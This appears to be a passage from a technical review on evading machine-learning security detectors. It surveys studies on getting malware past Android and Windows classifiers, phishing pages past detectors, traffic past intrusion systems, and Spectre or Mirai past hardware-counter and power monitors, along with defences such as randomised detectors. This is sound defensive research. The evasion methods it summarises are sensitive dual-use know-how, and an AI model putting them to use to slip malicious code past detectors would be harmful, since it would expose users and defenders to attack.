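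The first result covers a case where background matters only within a limited range of incomes. The bank can require an income above that range. If applicants can make the effort needed to reach it, everyone who qualifies will repay and the bank will make no errors. The rule stays optimal if applicants become willing to make even more effort. In simulations, the best classifier gave less weight to the non-causal feature as applicants became willing to make more effort, and eventually ignored it. Classifiers that used this feature did badly when applicants were willing to make more effort than the designers had planned for.

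When background matters at every income, a model that uses only causes leaves out some information, but its expected cross-entropy loss after people adapt is bounded. A model trained on all features has no such bound, because people can arbitrarily change how the non-causal features relate to the outcome, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Detectors seldom have this option, since all their inputs may be effects. The immediate cause of an infection is someone's decision to attack, which the defender can't observe. Observable causes, such as outdated software, mostly help estimate the prior. Suppose outdated software raises the odds of infection tenfold, from 1:99 to 10:99. The probability is still about 9%, so an alarm based on this alone would usually be false. Causes can also change after they have produced their effects. An intruder could install the missing update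 after breaking in, which would lower the estimated risk without removing the malware.

The same problem occurs in medicine. Kostin and colleagues use a simplified causal graph of skin cancer with two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The first group of symptoms looks different in populations with different skin tones. A model that uses only the causes avoids this problem but ignores every symptom. If the second group of symptoms looks the same across populations, adding it keeps the model stable and may make it more accurate. A doctor can't determine from the causal graph alone whether those symptoms do look the same.

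Causal inputs showed no advantage in tests on real data either. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the original domain and in new ones. Restricting the inputs also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between domains. Algorithms designed to find the causes automatically either failed to run or selected variables that worked no better.

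*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers an explanation. Many of the non-causal features in these tasks had a stable relationship with the outcome across domains, while several of the supposed causes did not. The tests therefore show that non-causal features are useful when they happen to be stable, but provide little evidence about attackers, who have a reason to destroy that stability.

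*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) examines how causal and non-causal features behave when people adapt to a model. If the model uses only non-causal features, people can change them without changing the outcome, so the probability of the outcome given the features changes. Different original values can also become the same altered value, and collecting more data doesn't remove the resulting uncertainty. If the model uses only causes, adaptation changes how common each value is but not the probability of the outcome given that value, provided that the unobserved causes are independent of the observed ones.

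The researchers then tested a method that uses both kinds of feature and anticipates changes in the outcome as well as in the features. They used real data on card fraud and spam, but simulated how people would respond and how outcomes would change. On card fraud, a classifier that ignored adaptation was 66.7% accurate, one that anticipated only gaming reached 78.4%, and the new method reached 86.6%. On spam, the figures were 75.4%, 84.0% and 92.4%. A model that used only causes improved with retraining, but much less than the new method did.

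On the spam data, the estimated accuracy of the classifier designed to anticipate only gaming would have been 91.2%, about seven points too high, because the estimate was based on outcomes never changing. The classifier had encouraged some people to increase a feature beyond the point where more of it was beneficial, which turned good outcomes into bad ones. On the card fraud data, much of the new method's advantage came from people whose outcomes actually improved. A malware detector can gain in this way only if attackers respond by giving up the malware.

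## Evading detectors of malicious files and phishing pages

A malware detector usually computes a score from a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that software extracts from the file. A researcher testing the detector can change these numbers directly, which is called a feature-space attack. A real attacker has to change the file itself, and the changed file must still work. This is called a problem-space attack, and it is usually much harder.

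### From a feature vector to a working file

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains how attacks on a file's features relate to attacks that change the file itself. Let z be the file, F the software that extracts its features, and E = F(z) the resulting features. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ that brings the score of E + δ below the alarm threshold. To carry out the attack, the attacker needs a working file whose features are E + δ, and usually has no way to compute one. Many files can have the same features, and some feature vectors don't correspond to any working file. Images are easier to attack because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

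Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a real edit must meet. The first is the set of available transformations, meaning the edits the attacker can make automatically. Malware authors often only add material, since removing code may break the program.

The second constraint, preserved semantics, is that the edited file must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers check for equivalence with a set of tests. Malware also has conserved features, and changing any one of them alone breaks the malicious function.

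The third is plausibility, meaning the file should look ordinary to a human analyst. The last is robustness to preprocessing. Defenders may clean up a file before extracting its features, for example by deleting code that never runs, and the attacker's edit has to survive the cleanup.

Meeting these constraints changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. If the attacker adds a call to some function, the program also needs valid inputs for the call and the libraries it depends on, and these may alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the results "side-effect features". They are by-products of the attacker's edit, not the effects of the malware that the detector relies on, so "incidental feature changes" is a clearer name. If T is the edit and η the incidental change, the new file has the features

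F(T(z)) = E + δ + η

The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and η may raise or lower the suspicion score. The same edit can also produce a different η in a different file.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists. If an edited file evades the detector, then changing the original file's features directly to match the edited file's would evade it too. The proof assumes that the feature-space attacker can make every change that a real edit could produce. Under that assumption, a detector that withstands all feature-space attacks also withstands all problem-space attacks.

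A successful feature-space attack doesn't show that anyone could build the corresponding file, unless the attacker can set each feature to any permitted value without changing the others.

### Android malware that still runs

The team then built a problem-space attack on DREBIN, a detector for Android malware. DREBIN records which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses, and adds up their weights. They trained the detector on two thirds of a collection of about 170,000 apps and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attack copied code from benign apps into malicious ones and ensured that the copied code never ran, so the malware behaved as before.

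Every malicious app that the tool finished rewriting evaded DREBIN. Bugs in the tool stopped it from finishing between 11% and 27% of the apps, depending on the setting, and the success rate excludes these. Rewriting usually took less than 100 seconds per app. The researchers confirmed that the finished apps installed and started on an emulator, but didn't test every function.

A piece of code copied for one innocent-looking feature could bring along other features that looked malicious, and the researchers discarded any piece that would have raised suspicion overall. Early versions of the attack also added too many permissions, so the researchers limited each piece to adding at most one.

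They also attacked Sec-SVM, a variant of DREBIN that limits the weight of any single feature so that an attacker has to change more of them. With this limit, Sec-SVM caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN. The limit did not stop the attack, which had to change more features but again succeeded on every app that the software could rewrite. One piece of copied code changes many features at once, and the rewritten apps were similar to those made to evade DREBIN on measures such as app size.

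Feature-space tests can therefore underestimate a detector's strength if they count attacks that nobody could carry out, or overestimate it if they measure the attacker's effort by the number of features changed.

### Making malware look like office software

A Windows program lists the operating-system functions it uses, called imports. A program that imports functions for encrypting files probably does something different from a text editor, so many detectors use imports as evidence. An attacker can add imports without removing existing ones.

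Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, studied how much this helps an attacker. They collected 3,799 Windows executables, of which 678 were malware and the rest belonged to five benign categories, such as office tools and multimedia software. They represented each file as a vector of 2,713 ones and zeros, each recording whether the file had a particular import. The detector combined four classifiers and recognized 87.5% of the malware before any attack.

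The attacker in this study knows which features the detector uses and has similar training data, but can't see inside it. For each malicious file, the attack picks the benign category the file already resembles most. A neural network then chooses which imports to add. The study compares this method with two simpler ones: adding the most common imports in the chosen category, and adding imports at random. The table gives the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

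| Imports added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Random imports hardly helped, so the benefit came from which imports the network selected. But the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for 20 imports.

Of the files that evaded the detector with 20 added imports, 99% ended up in the intended category. The attack aims for the category that each file already resembles, which makes this rate less impressive. Even with 20 random imports, 84% of the malware that the detector missed ended up in that category.

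All these figures come from changing zeros to ones in a feature vector. The researchers also edited ten real malicious files, adding 50 imports to each, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 commercial antivirus engines. On average, 48.7 engines flagged the original files and 22.3 flagged the edited ones. The reduction ranged from 31% to 75%.

That is a large drop, but the imports may not explain all of it. Adding them required rebuilding part of each file, which could by itself defeat engines that look for known byte patterns. Dautartas and colleagues report no control test, such as the same rebuilding with random imports or none. They also argue, based on how they made the edit, that the files still work, but they report no test runs. At least 12 engines still flagged every edited file, so anyone who checked several engines would probably have received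 a warning.

The incidental changes could also have made the files look more suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues had criticized an earlier attack for altering the import table in a way that malware authors are known to use and simple checks could catch. On these ten files, the rebuilding evidently helped the attacker more than it hurt.

The attack relies on adding features that lower the detector's suspicion score, so it would fail against a monotone detector, whose score never falls when features are added.

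### The cost of evading a phishing detector

Phishing pages imitate real websites to steal passwords. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) asked how much work it takes to get such a page past a detector. They used a standard collection of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. The collection describes each site by 30 features, each marked as typical of phishing, neutral, or typical of a legitimate site.

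The researchers trained four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On ordinary test data the AUROC was between 0.979 and 0.995, which is close to perfect. They then took 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught and computed the minimal evasion cost of each:

MEC(E) = the lowest total cost of changing E into some E′ that the classifier accepts

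The cost unit represents time. One unit is a change the phishing site's operator can make within a day, and four units correspond to several weeks of building up something outside the operator's direct control, such as visitor traffic. Moving a feature of the page itself from "phishing" to "neutral" takes 1 unit, and moving it to "legitimate" takes 2. The same moves take 4 and 8 units for features such as the age of the domain. Time is a sensible measure because phishing campaigns are short, with a median duration of under 21 hours in earlier research that Allagan and colleagues cite.

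The median minimal evasion cost was 2 for all four classifiers, so half the sites they caught could get through after two one-day changes or one change of double the cost. With a budget of 4, nearly all could. XGBoost, the most accurate classifier, was no better on this measure than the least accurate one.

The three most frequently changed features accounted for 82% to 96% of all edits, depending on the classifier. For one of the tree-based classifiers, they were where the page's links lead, its security certificate and where its forms send data. This agrees with the simple model of strategic classification, in which people change whichever feature has the most weight relative to the effort or expense of changing it. A certificate, for example, strongly influences the verdict, and a phisher can get one free within a day.

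Allagan and colleagues also prove that if a share α of the detected sites can evade detection with a single edit of the lowest possible cost, then at least that share has a minimal evasion cost no higher than the cost of that edit. This follows almost directly from the definition. It doesn't prove that every classifier using these features must be weak, because α depends on the classifier. The finding that four quite different classifiers had equally low evasion costs is better evidence for that claim.

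One possible defence is to remove the features that attackers can easily change. The researchers tested a set of eight features that were mostly hard to change but still included the certificate. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 93–97% to 87–90%, while the median cost of evasion stayed at 2. Almost every evasion began with a change to the certificate.

The smaller set of features helped only when the researchers also assumed that a phisher could never make a hard-to-change feature look fully legitimate. The three tree-based classifiers then caught 17% to 19% of the sites no matter what the attacker did within the budget of 18 units. On many of these sites the certificate already looked legitimate, so changing it could not help the attacker. The other sites could evade detection as easily as before, and logistic regression did not improve. With all 30 features, the assumption made no difference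 to any classifier, because the attacker could use the easier features instead.

Leaving in one feature that attackers could easily change therefore undid most of the benefit of removing the others. Each of the six feature sets in the study included at least one such feature, so the study doesn't show how accurate or robust a detector without any would be.

The figure of 2 also depends on costs that the researchers assigned. When they doubled the cost of changing the page's own features, the median doubled to 4. The ranking of features by cost is more reliable than the numbers, since changing a page will almost always be faster than acquiring an old domain. The collection dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals, such as whether a page looks like a particular bank's website. The attack was also carried out only in feature space, so nobody built the altered pages or checked, for example, that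 a page whose forms appeared to send data to a legitimate place could still deliver passwords to the attacker.

### Are such attacks practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger, at least for systems that look for attacks in network traffic. These systems compute features such as the number, size and timing of the packets in a connection.

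They argue that an outsider can't see the features or verdicts of such a system, because its alerts go to the network's administrators. They add that an attacker with enough access to read those alerts would hardly need a sophisticated attack on the model.

Attackers also have limited control over a connection's features. Many features describe the target's replies, which the attacker doesn't write. Others depend on one another, so an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. Changing a packet may also make it invalid or harmless, and elShehaby and Matrawy complain that researchers who publish attacks seldom check whether the altered traffic would still do damage.

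They concede that three approaches could work, but see a drawback in each:

- An attacker can pad packets with random bytes, without knowing anything about the detector. This is easy, but it may have no effect or even make the traffic more suspicious.
- An attacker can infer the detector's behaviour indirectly, for instance from response times. These signals also vary with the load on the network, and collecting them takes long enough that someone may notice.
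- An attacker can train a substitute model on intercepted traffic and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real detector. The main example of this approach assumed that the attacker had half of the detector's training data.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining makes an attacker's knowledge obsolete. They trained three detectors on a public collection of network traffic and retrained them daily, without showing them any examples of evasion. A white-box attacker designed changes to the feature vectors using the first day's model. Against that model, one such attack reduced the detection rate of a simple neural network from 100% to 51%. Against the next day's model, the same attack left it at 88%. A linear classifier fell from 100% to zero and was back at 100% a day later.

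The linear classifier's recovery may not be typical. An attack on a linear model pushes each feature in the direction set by its weight, so it should still work the next day if the weights have barely changed. The attack had no effect, which suggests that the second day's traffic produced a very different model. Retraining might offer much less protection on a network whose traffic is similar from day to day. The neural network still missed 12% of attacks, having missed practically none before. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that retraining probably doesn't affect blind changes such as random padding, because these don't depend on knowledge of the model.

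Later work weakens some of their objections. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, describe an attack on detectors for industrial networks. It changes only the timing of the attacker's own packets, not their contents. Such detectors usually divide traffic into time windows and compute statistics for each one, so small shifts in timing can move packets into a different window and change those statistics. The attacker never queries the detector and needs no model of normal traffic.

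In tests on two industrial datasets, the timing attack reduced detection of attacks whose connections had enough packets, but had almost no effect on other categories of attack. A method that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded more often. The timing attack therefore answers the objection about knowledge, but only for some traffic.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes PANDA, a method that addresses another objection, that an attacker can't turn a changed feature vector back into real packets. PANDA reversibly represents a sequence of packets as an image, so an attacker can alter the image to fool a substitute model and then convert it back into valid packets. But those packets might no longer be harmful, and they might not fool the real detector.

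elShehaby and Matrawy make a good case that many published attacks on network detectors assume too much. Their case is weaker for malicious files and phishing pages. The author of a malicious file controls all of it, can check that it still works, and can often test it against a copy of a commercial detector. Attackers may not need many tests either. When Allagan and colleagues limited the phisher to 50 queries, the share of sites that the detector still caught at a budget of 2 rose by at most eight percentage points.

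Even for network traffic, the argument shows that evasion is difficult for outsiders. It doesn't show that the detectors are robust, because an attacker who finds a simple change that works can use it without knowing why.

### Evading a classifier and a drift detector together

Malware and ordinary software both change over time, so a classifier trained on older files becomes less accurate. Some defenders add a drift detector, which looks for files unlike anything in the training data and passes them to a human analyst. An attacker then has to make a malicious file look benign to the classifier without making it look unfamiliar to the drift detector.

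*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests this combination on Windows and Android malware. The attacker has a tenth of the defender's training data, uses it to build a substitute model, and computes a single change for every malicious file. The change can increase features but not decrease them. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file benign and the file isn't among the 500 that the drift detector ranks as most unusual.

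When the defender used only the classifier, larger changes generally made the attack more successful. On the Windows data, where features range from 0 to 1, raising the limit on changes to each modifiable feature from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the success rate from 78% to 100%. But when the defender also used a drift detector called CADE, increasing an already large change could make the attack less successful.

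CADE uses a neural network to compress each file into a few numbers, placing files of the same class close together. It then measures how far a new file lies from the centre of each class:

anomaly score = |d − m| / (b × m)

Here d is the file's distance from the centre, m is the median distance for training files of that class, and b is a constant. CADE takes the lower of the scores for the malicious and benign classes, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class. A moderate change can move malware towards the benign files, but a larger one can move it past them into a region with no training data.

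The classifier misses this because it uses the ratio of two likelihoods, which doesn't show whether both are tiny. Suppose a heavily altered file has features that occur in one in a trillion malicious files and one in a billion benign ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/1,000, which is strong evidence that the file is benign, even though its features are extremely rare in both classes.

The protection depends on how the drift detector measures how unusual a file is. Transcendent, the other system in the study, uses the file's distance from the boundary between the two classes. It therefore rates a file far out on the benign side as typical, even if the file looks nothing like real benign software. As a result, large changes designed to fool a substitute classifier were more successful against Transcendent than against CADE.

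The pattern wasn't perfectly regular with CADE either. On the Android data, two of the three attack versions succeeded less often when the attacker could change 100 features instead of 50. Success could rise again at 200 features, when the attacker also had a larger set of features to choose from.

Drift detection also takes up analysts' time. They would have had to inspect 500 files in each test, which is 8% of the 6,212 new files in the Windows test and 12% of the 4,103 in the Android test.

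Yang and colleagues changed feature vectors rather than files. On the Windows data, they allowed changes only to the 17 of 2,381 features that an attacker could alter without breaking a program. On the Android data, they assumed that an attacker could add any of 16,978 features. Real Android apps may be harder to disguise from both detectors at once, because each edit brings incidental changes that could make an app look stranger.

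## Evading detectors that read processor counters and power use

A detector can monitor a program while it runs, instead of examining its file, by reading the processor's event counts or measuring the device's power use. An attacker can alter both measurements by making the malware do extra work or spread its work over a longer time, but this usually slows the malware down.

### From a trace to a verdict

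A hardware performance counter is a register in a processor that counts a particular low-level event, such as a cache miss or a branch misprediction. A cache miss occurs when the processor doesn't find data in its small, fast memory and has to fetch it from somewhere slower. A branch misprediction occurs when the processor, trying to start work early, wrongly guesses which way a program will go at a decision point. Chip makers added these counters to help programmers find bottlenecks. *HPCCFA* (2026) notes that some counts, such as the number of completed instructions, are the same every time the same code runs, whereas cache hits and misses can vary.

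Some processors can count more than 100 kinds of event, but only a few at a time. In *Intelligent Malware Detection based on Hardware Performance Counters*, Sayadi, He and colleagues put the usual number of counter registers at two to eight. The defender therefore has to choose which events to monitor, and some malware may barely affect those events.

A power trace is a series of current or power readings. The monitor on the pharmaceutical compounder took them at the wall outlet. *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring* (2017) measured four supply lines inside a desktop computer before and after infecting it with rootkits. With one rootkit, opening a web browser used visibly more power in a third of the comparisons made right after infection and in all of those made after a restart.

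Software processes counter readings in the same way as the compounder's power trace. It cuts them into short time windows, computes features and classifies each window. A final rule then combines the labels. For example, *Hydra* (Propp and Zahedi, 2026) reads the counters every 10 milliseconds, adds up the events in each 140-millisecond window, and labels a program malicious if most of its windows are classified as malicious.

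Encrypting a malicious file hides its contents from a scanner, but the processor can only run the decrypted instructions, which affects the counters and the power draw. Obfuscated code, such as polymorphic malware, also leaves a similar trace if it still does similar work. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes an essential assumption of hardware-based detection, that malware in the same family is meant to do similar things, whatever its code looks like. The assumption fails if the attacker deliberately changes how much work the program does, or when it does it.

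### Accuracy without an evading attacker

In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) question whether malicious programs produce distinctive counts at all. Ransomware encrypts files to extort money, but it uses the same cryptographic functions as legitimate software that encrypts files to protect them, and the counters don't record who holds the key. Counts produced by encryption would then be about as likely to come from ransomware as from legitimate software, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1.

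The Boston University team reviewed eight earlier studies and found at least two flaws in each. Several ran programs in virtual machines, where the counts differ from those on real hardware. Five used fewer than 1,000 programs. Four put different runs of the same program in both the training and test data, so the detector could score well by recognizing programs it had already seen.

In their own experiment, the researchers ran 962 malicious and 962 benign Windows programs 32 times each on real hardware while counting six kinds of event. They then divided the data into training and test sets in two ways. The first split the runs at random, as the earlier studies had done. The second kept all runs of a program in the same set, so every test program was new to the detector.

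| Classifier | Detection rate, split by run | Detection rate, split by program | Precision, split by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.4% | 77.9% | 82.7% |
| Decision tree | 83.8% | 77.4% | 83.2% |
| AdaBoost | 71.7% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| Neural network | 75.4% | 22.2% | 91.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 8.0% | 5.4% | 56.7% |

The table exaggerates the neural network's drop in performance because it shows only one split. The team also repeated the test 1,000 times with different splits and computed the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and detection rate that is low if either is low. With either splitting method, the mean F1 was about 74% for the neural network and about 84% for the random forest, though the neural network's score varied widely between splits. Splitting by program made the results less consistent but barely changed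 the averages, so failing to split by program probably explains little of the earlier studies' optimistic results.

The low accuracy under both methods is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues warn that their best detector would wrongly flag 198 of the 1,323 programs in a default Windows 7 installation. They calculated this from the share of alarms that are false, but they should have used the false-alarm rate, which is the share of benign programs that trigger an alarm. With equal numbers of malicious and benign programs, the random forest's results in the table imply a false-alarm rate of 14.5%, which gives a similar total of about 192 programs. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 5.4.

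A different choice of events might do better, because the team chose its six events from runs of seven benchmark programs, none of them malware. During the experiment, the benign programs had internet access and the malware did not, which could have made the two groups easier or harder to tell apart.

In a final test, the researchers built ransomware into the text editor Notepad++ and made it pause between files. Five of the six classifiers never correctly flagged the modified editor. The sixth, AdaBoost, had a precision of 51%, so about half its alarms were for the ordinary editor. The ransomware changed the counts, but the changes were small compared with the editor's normal variation.

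### Disguising malware in a power trace

*Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection* (Zargarzadeh and Islam, 2026) tested whether malware can evade a power monitor by running extra code. The test used Mirai, which takes over internet-connected devices and scans the network for more. The scanning causes regular spikes in power use.

The researchers ran Mirai on five Android phones, each with a chip that measures the battery current. They read the current 1,000 times a second and divided the readings into windows of 150 milliseconds. They trained six neural networks to distinguish an idle phone, a phone running an ordinary smart-device service, and a phone running Mirai.

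The attacker in this study can modify Mirai and knows that the detector uses power readings, but can't see inside the detector or tamper with the readings. The researchers made four versions of the malware by adding useless computations to its scanning phase, which slowed each version by a different amount. The computations change the height of the spikes in the power readings, and the delays disrupt their rhythm.

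The table shows how often each network classified the modified Mirai as harmless activity, averaged over the four versions. An LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences.

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified traces | Modified Mirai missed | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way LSTM with convolution | 96% | 68% | 23% |
| Temporal convolution | 95% | 63% | 27% |
| Two-way LSTM | 91% | 63% | 23% |
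| Convolution with attention | 72% | 49% | 26% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 65% | 82% | 5% |
| LSTM | 64% | 90% | 8% |

The average miss rate across all six networks is 69%. (The paper's abstract gives 75.2%.) The two least accurate networks had the highest miss rates, but they had probably missed a lot of unmodified Mirai too. The results for the two most accurate networks are better evidence that the attack works, because these networks made few mistakes on unmodified traces but missed about two thirds of the modified ones.

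Zargarzadeh and Islam also timed the original and modified malware. The versions with "minimal" and "significant" slowdowns each escaped detection 70% of the time on average, so the heavier modification did not help the attacker. Slower scanning also makes Mirai find fewer devices to infect, and a defender could look for unusually long scans.

Retraining the networks on modified traces reduced the average miss rate to 18%. But the researchers tested them on the same four versions used in the retraining and report no false-alarm rates, so the networks could have improved only by flagging more of everything, including harmless programs. Adding random noise to the readings was a worse defence, since three of the six networks then missed more of the modified malware than before.

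### Pacing a Spectre attack

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counters may be better suited to detecting attacks on the processor itself. Spectre, a family of such attacks, exploits the processor's guesses about what a program will do next, so that the processor briefly runs instructions that read secret data. The processor discards the results if the guess was wrong, but by then the instructions have changed the cache. The attacker works out the secret by timing memory accesses.

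Published accuracy can be misleading. Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed proposed detectors for attacks that spy through the cache and concluded that most of the promising results were unlikely to carry over to realistic use.

Kotha (2026), in *Characterizing the Variance Envelope*, measured how Spectre's traces change when the attacker paces the attack by slowing down or grouping the work into bursts. The experiments covered four processors and several levels of background activity, and compared two ways of reading the cache. Flush+Reload times access to memory that the attacker shares with the victim, while Prime+Probe fills part of the cache with the attacker's own data and checks what the victim has displaced.

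Without pacing, the clearest sign of an attack was an unusually low rate of branch mispredictions. On one Intel processor, the median rate was about 1% for the attacks and 16.5% for ordinary software, because an attack repeats the same short loop, which becomes easy for the processor to predict. Miss rates in the fastest level of the cache were a less consistent sign. The median was 11.9% for Prime+Probe, 9.4% for ordinary software and 2.7% for Flush+Reload, so a detector that flagged only high miss rates would fail to detect Flush+Reload.

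Pacing affected the three attacks differently:

- **Spectre variant 1 with Prime+Probe.** Cache misses and branch mispredictions changed together until the attack looked the same as the lightest benign activity.
- **Spectre variant 2 with Flush+Reload.** The attack remained conspicuous, with many cache misses and few mispredictions, even under heavy pacing.
- **Spectre variant 1 with Flush+Reload.** Mispredictions rose into the range of ordinary software, but the rate of cache misses stayed high.

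These findings come from plots of the two rates, not from measuring how often a trained classifier detected each attack. Kotha trained a neural network on data from an idle Intel machine. It was almost perfect on that machine and on a newer Intel processor, but its F1 score fell to 0.54 on the first machine when other programs were using a lot of memory. On paced attacks on an ARM processor, it caught no attack samples, so its F1 score was zero. That last test changed both the processor and the pacing, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to pacing.

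A quiet trace can also mean that the attack failed. On an AMD processor, Prime+Probe produced cache readings much like an idle machine's because the cache's layout prevented the attack from working.

Kotha doesn't measure how much pacing slows the theft of data. Dipta, Tan and Gulmezoglu report in *Systematical Evasion from Learning-based Microarchitecture Detection Tools* that a broader set of changes for getting past the detectors made Spectre-type and cache attacks take about 50% longer on average.

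### Switching between detectors at random

*RHMD* (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017) showed how easily an attacker could evade a predictable detector, then proposed making the detector unpredictable. The attacker could test programs on a copy of the detector and used its verdicts to train an imitation. The data came from 3,000 malicious and 554 ordinary Windows programs.

The best imitation of a detector based on logistic regression gave the same verdict as the detector more than 99% of the time. The researchers then added instructions to the malware that changed the counts but not what the malware did. Adding instructions at random didn't help the malware evade detection, but adding instructions chosen using the imitation hid most of the malware from this detector and made it take only about 10% longer to run.

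Retraining the logistic regression detector on modified malware helped it catch more of that malware, but it then missed more of the unmodified malware, because no single weighted sum could separate both kinds from ordinary programs. A retrained neural network caught both. But the attacker could imitate the retrained network and evade it again, and after seven generations the network could no longer separate malware from ordinary programs. The malware also became slower with each generation, so a real attacker might have given up earlier.

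RHMD keeps a pool of detectors and picks one at random for each stretch of a program's execution. The largest pool had six detectors, which used three kinds of feature (the mix of instructions, patterns of memory access, and events such as taken branches) and two window lengths. The attacker's predictions of this pool's verdicts were wrong about 25% of the time. The modified malware could no longer evade detection reliably, and larger, more varied pools were harder to evade.

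The benefit depends on how often the detectors disagree. Suppose detector 1 is wrong about a share e₁ of programs and detector 2 about a share e₂, and that they are both wrong about a share b. There are only two possible verdicts, so the detectors agree whenever both are wrong. The share of programs on which they disagree is

D = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two detectors, even an attacker who knows both perfectly has to guess the verdict when they disagree. Half of those guesses will be wrong, so the attacker's error rate is D/2, where D is the rate at which the detectors disagree.

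For detectors with error rates of 20% and 10%, Khasawneh and colleagues give 15% as the attacker's lowest possible error. This assumes the detectors are never wrong about the same program. If detector 1 also makes every mistake that detector 2 makes, D, the share of programs on which they disagree, is only 10%, and the attacker's lowest possible error is 5%. If the detectors always give the same verdict, switching between them adds no protection.

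Suppose a defender picks one of two detectors at random, with equal odds, to check each window of measurements, and a single flagged window raises an alarm. If a modified program fools detector 1 but not detector 2, the defender will almost certainly catch it, because the chance that detector 1 checks all of the first ten windows is 1 in 1,024. But if the program fools both detectors, it escapes however the defender switches between them.

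Raising an alarm after a single flagged window also increases false alarms. If each window of a clean program has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, almost 10% of clean programs will set off an alarm within ten windows. RHMD instead averages the verdicts from many windows.

Even when nobody is trying to evade detection, random switching is less accurate than the best detector in the pool, because its accuracy on each window is the average of all of them. This loss is hard to avoid, because the defense relies on detectors that disagree, and detectors that are nearly always right also nearly always agree. The defense needs little extra hardware, as a version with three detectors increased a simple processor's area by 1.7% and its power use by 0.8%.

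The researchers also confirmed that an attacker who knows every detector in the pool can evade them one after another, though this slows the malware down more. They suggest choosing the pool at random from a larger set, but didn't test this. They acknowledge that no detector of this kind can stop an attacker who is willing to wait, because malware can run mostly ordinary code and do its own work as slowly as necessary. The defence matters most against malware that has to work quickly, such as programs that send spam or fake clicks on advertisements.

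RHMD's data came from a virtual machine and a slow instrumentation tool, both of which the Boston University team criticized, so its detection rates may not carry over to real hardware. The argument about disagreement doesn't depend on those rates.

Later work chose the switching probabilities more carefully. According to *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, this work modelled the problem as a game in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds, and looked for the probabilities that best detect both evasive and ordinary malware.

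### Varying the events

Propp and Zahedi argue that combining several models can't reveal evidence that the counters never recorded. Their system, Hydra, therefore changes which events the counters record while a program runs. It divides the run into three equal slices and can count a different set of events in each. The 11 available sets give 11³ = 1,331 possible sequences. Hydra learns a probability for each sequence from training data, then uses those probabilities to draw one at random when a program starts.

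The test was stricter than many earlier ones. It used about 17,000 samples, 90% of them benign, kept all samples from the same benign program together, and split the malware between training and testing by date. The table compares Hydra with the best detector that monitored a fixed set of events. Both used five models for each set of events.

| | Best fixed set | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99.5% | 99.7% |
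| False-alarm rate | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| Precision | 57.8% | 77.5% |
| F1 score | 0.731 | 0.872 |

Almost all the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Even so, if one program in a thousand were malicious, about 97% of Hydra's alarms would be false. The benign samples also came mostly from standard benchmark programs, which may be easier to distinguish from malware than the software on an office computer.

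Propp and Zahedi also measured how often one detector was right when another was wrong. The best fixed detector counted only branches and branch mispredictions. A detector that counted cache and other memory events made more mistakes overall, but correctly classified 88% of the programs that the branch detector got wrong. Another detector, which counted the same two branch events plus two memory events, correctly classified only 9% of them. Monitoring different events can therefore help more than adding events to the same set.

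But this doesn't show that the detectors would catch malware that the others miss. At the rates in the table, the branch detector would have raised about 1,200 false alarms and missed only eight or nine malicious samples, so the figures of 88% and 9% almost entirely reflect false alarms. An attacker looks for malware that every detector misses, and there were too few misses to measure how often the detectors miss the same samples.

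Propp and Zahedi haven't tested Hydra against an attacker who tries to evade it. They suggest that choosing the sequence at random could make evasion harder, but Hydra sets the probabilities to classify its training samples well, not to make the sequence unpredictable. If one sequence classified those samples best, Hydra could choose it almost every time, leaving an attacker with a nearly fixed detector to imitate.

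## Detecting hidden AI training from chip telemetry and power draw

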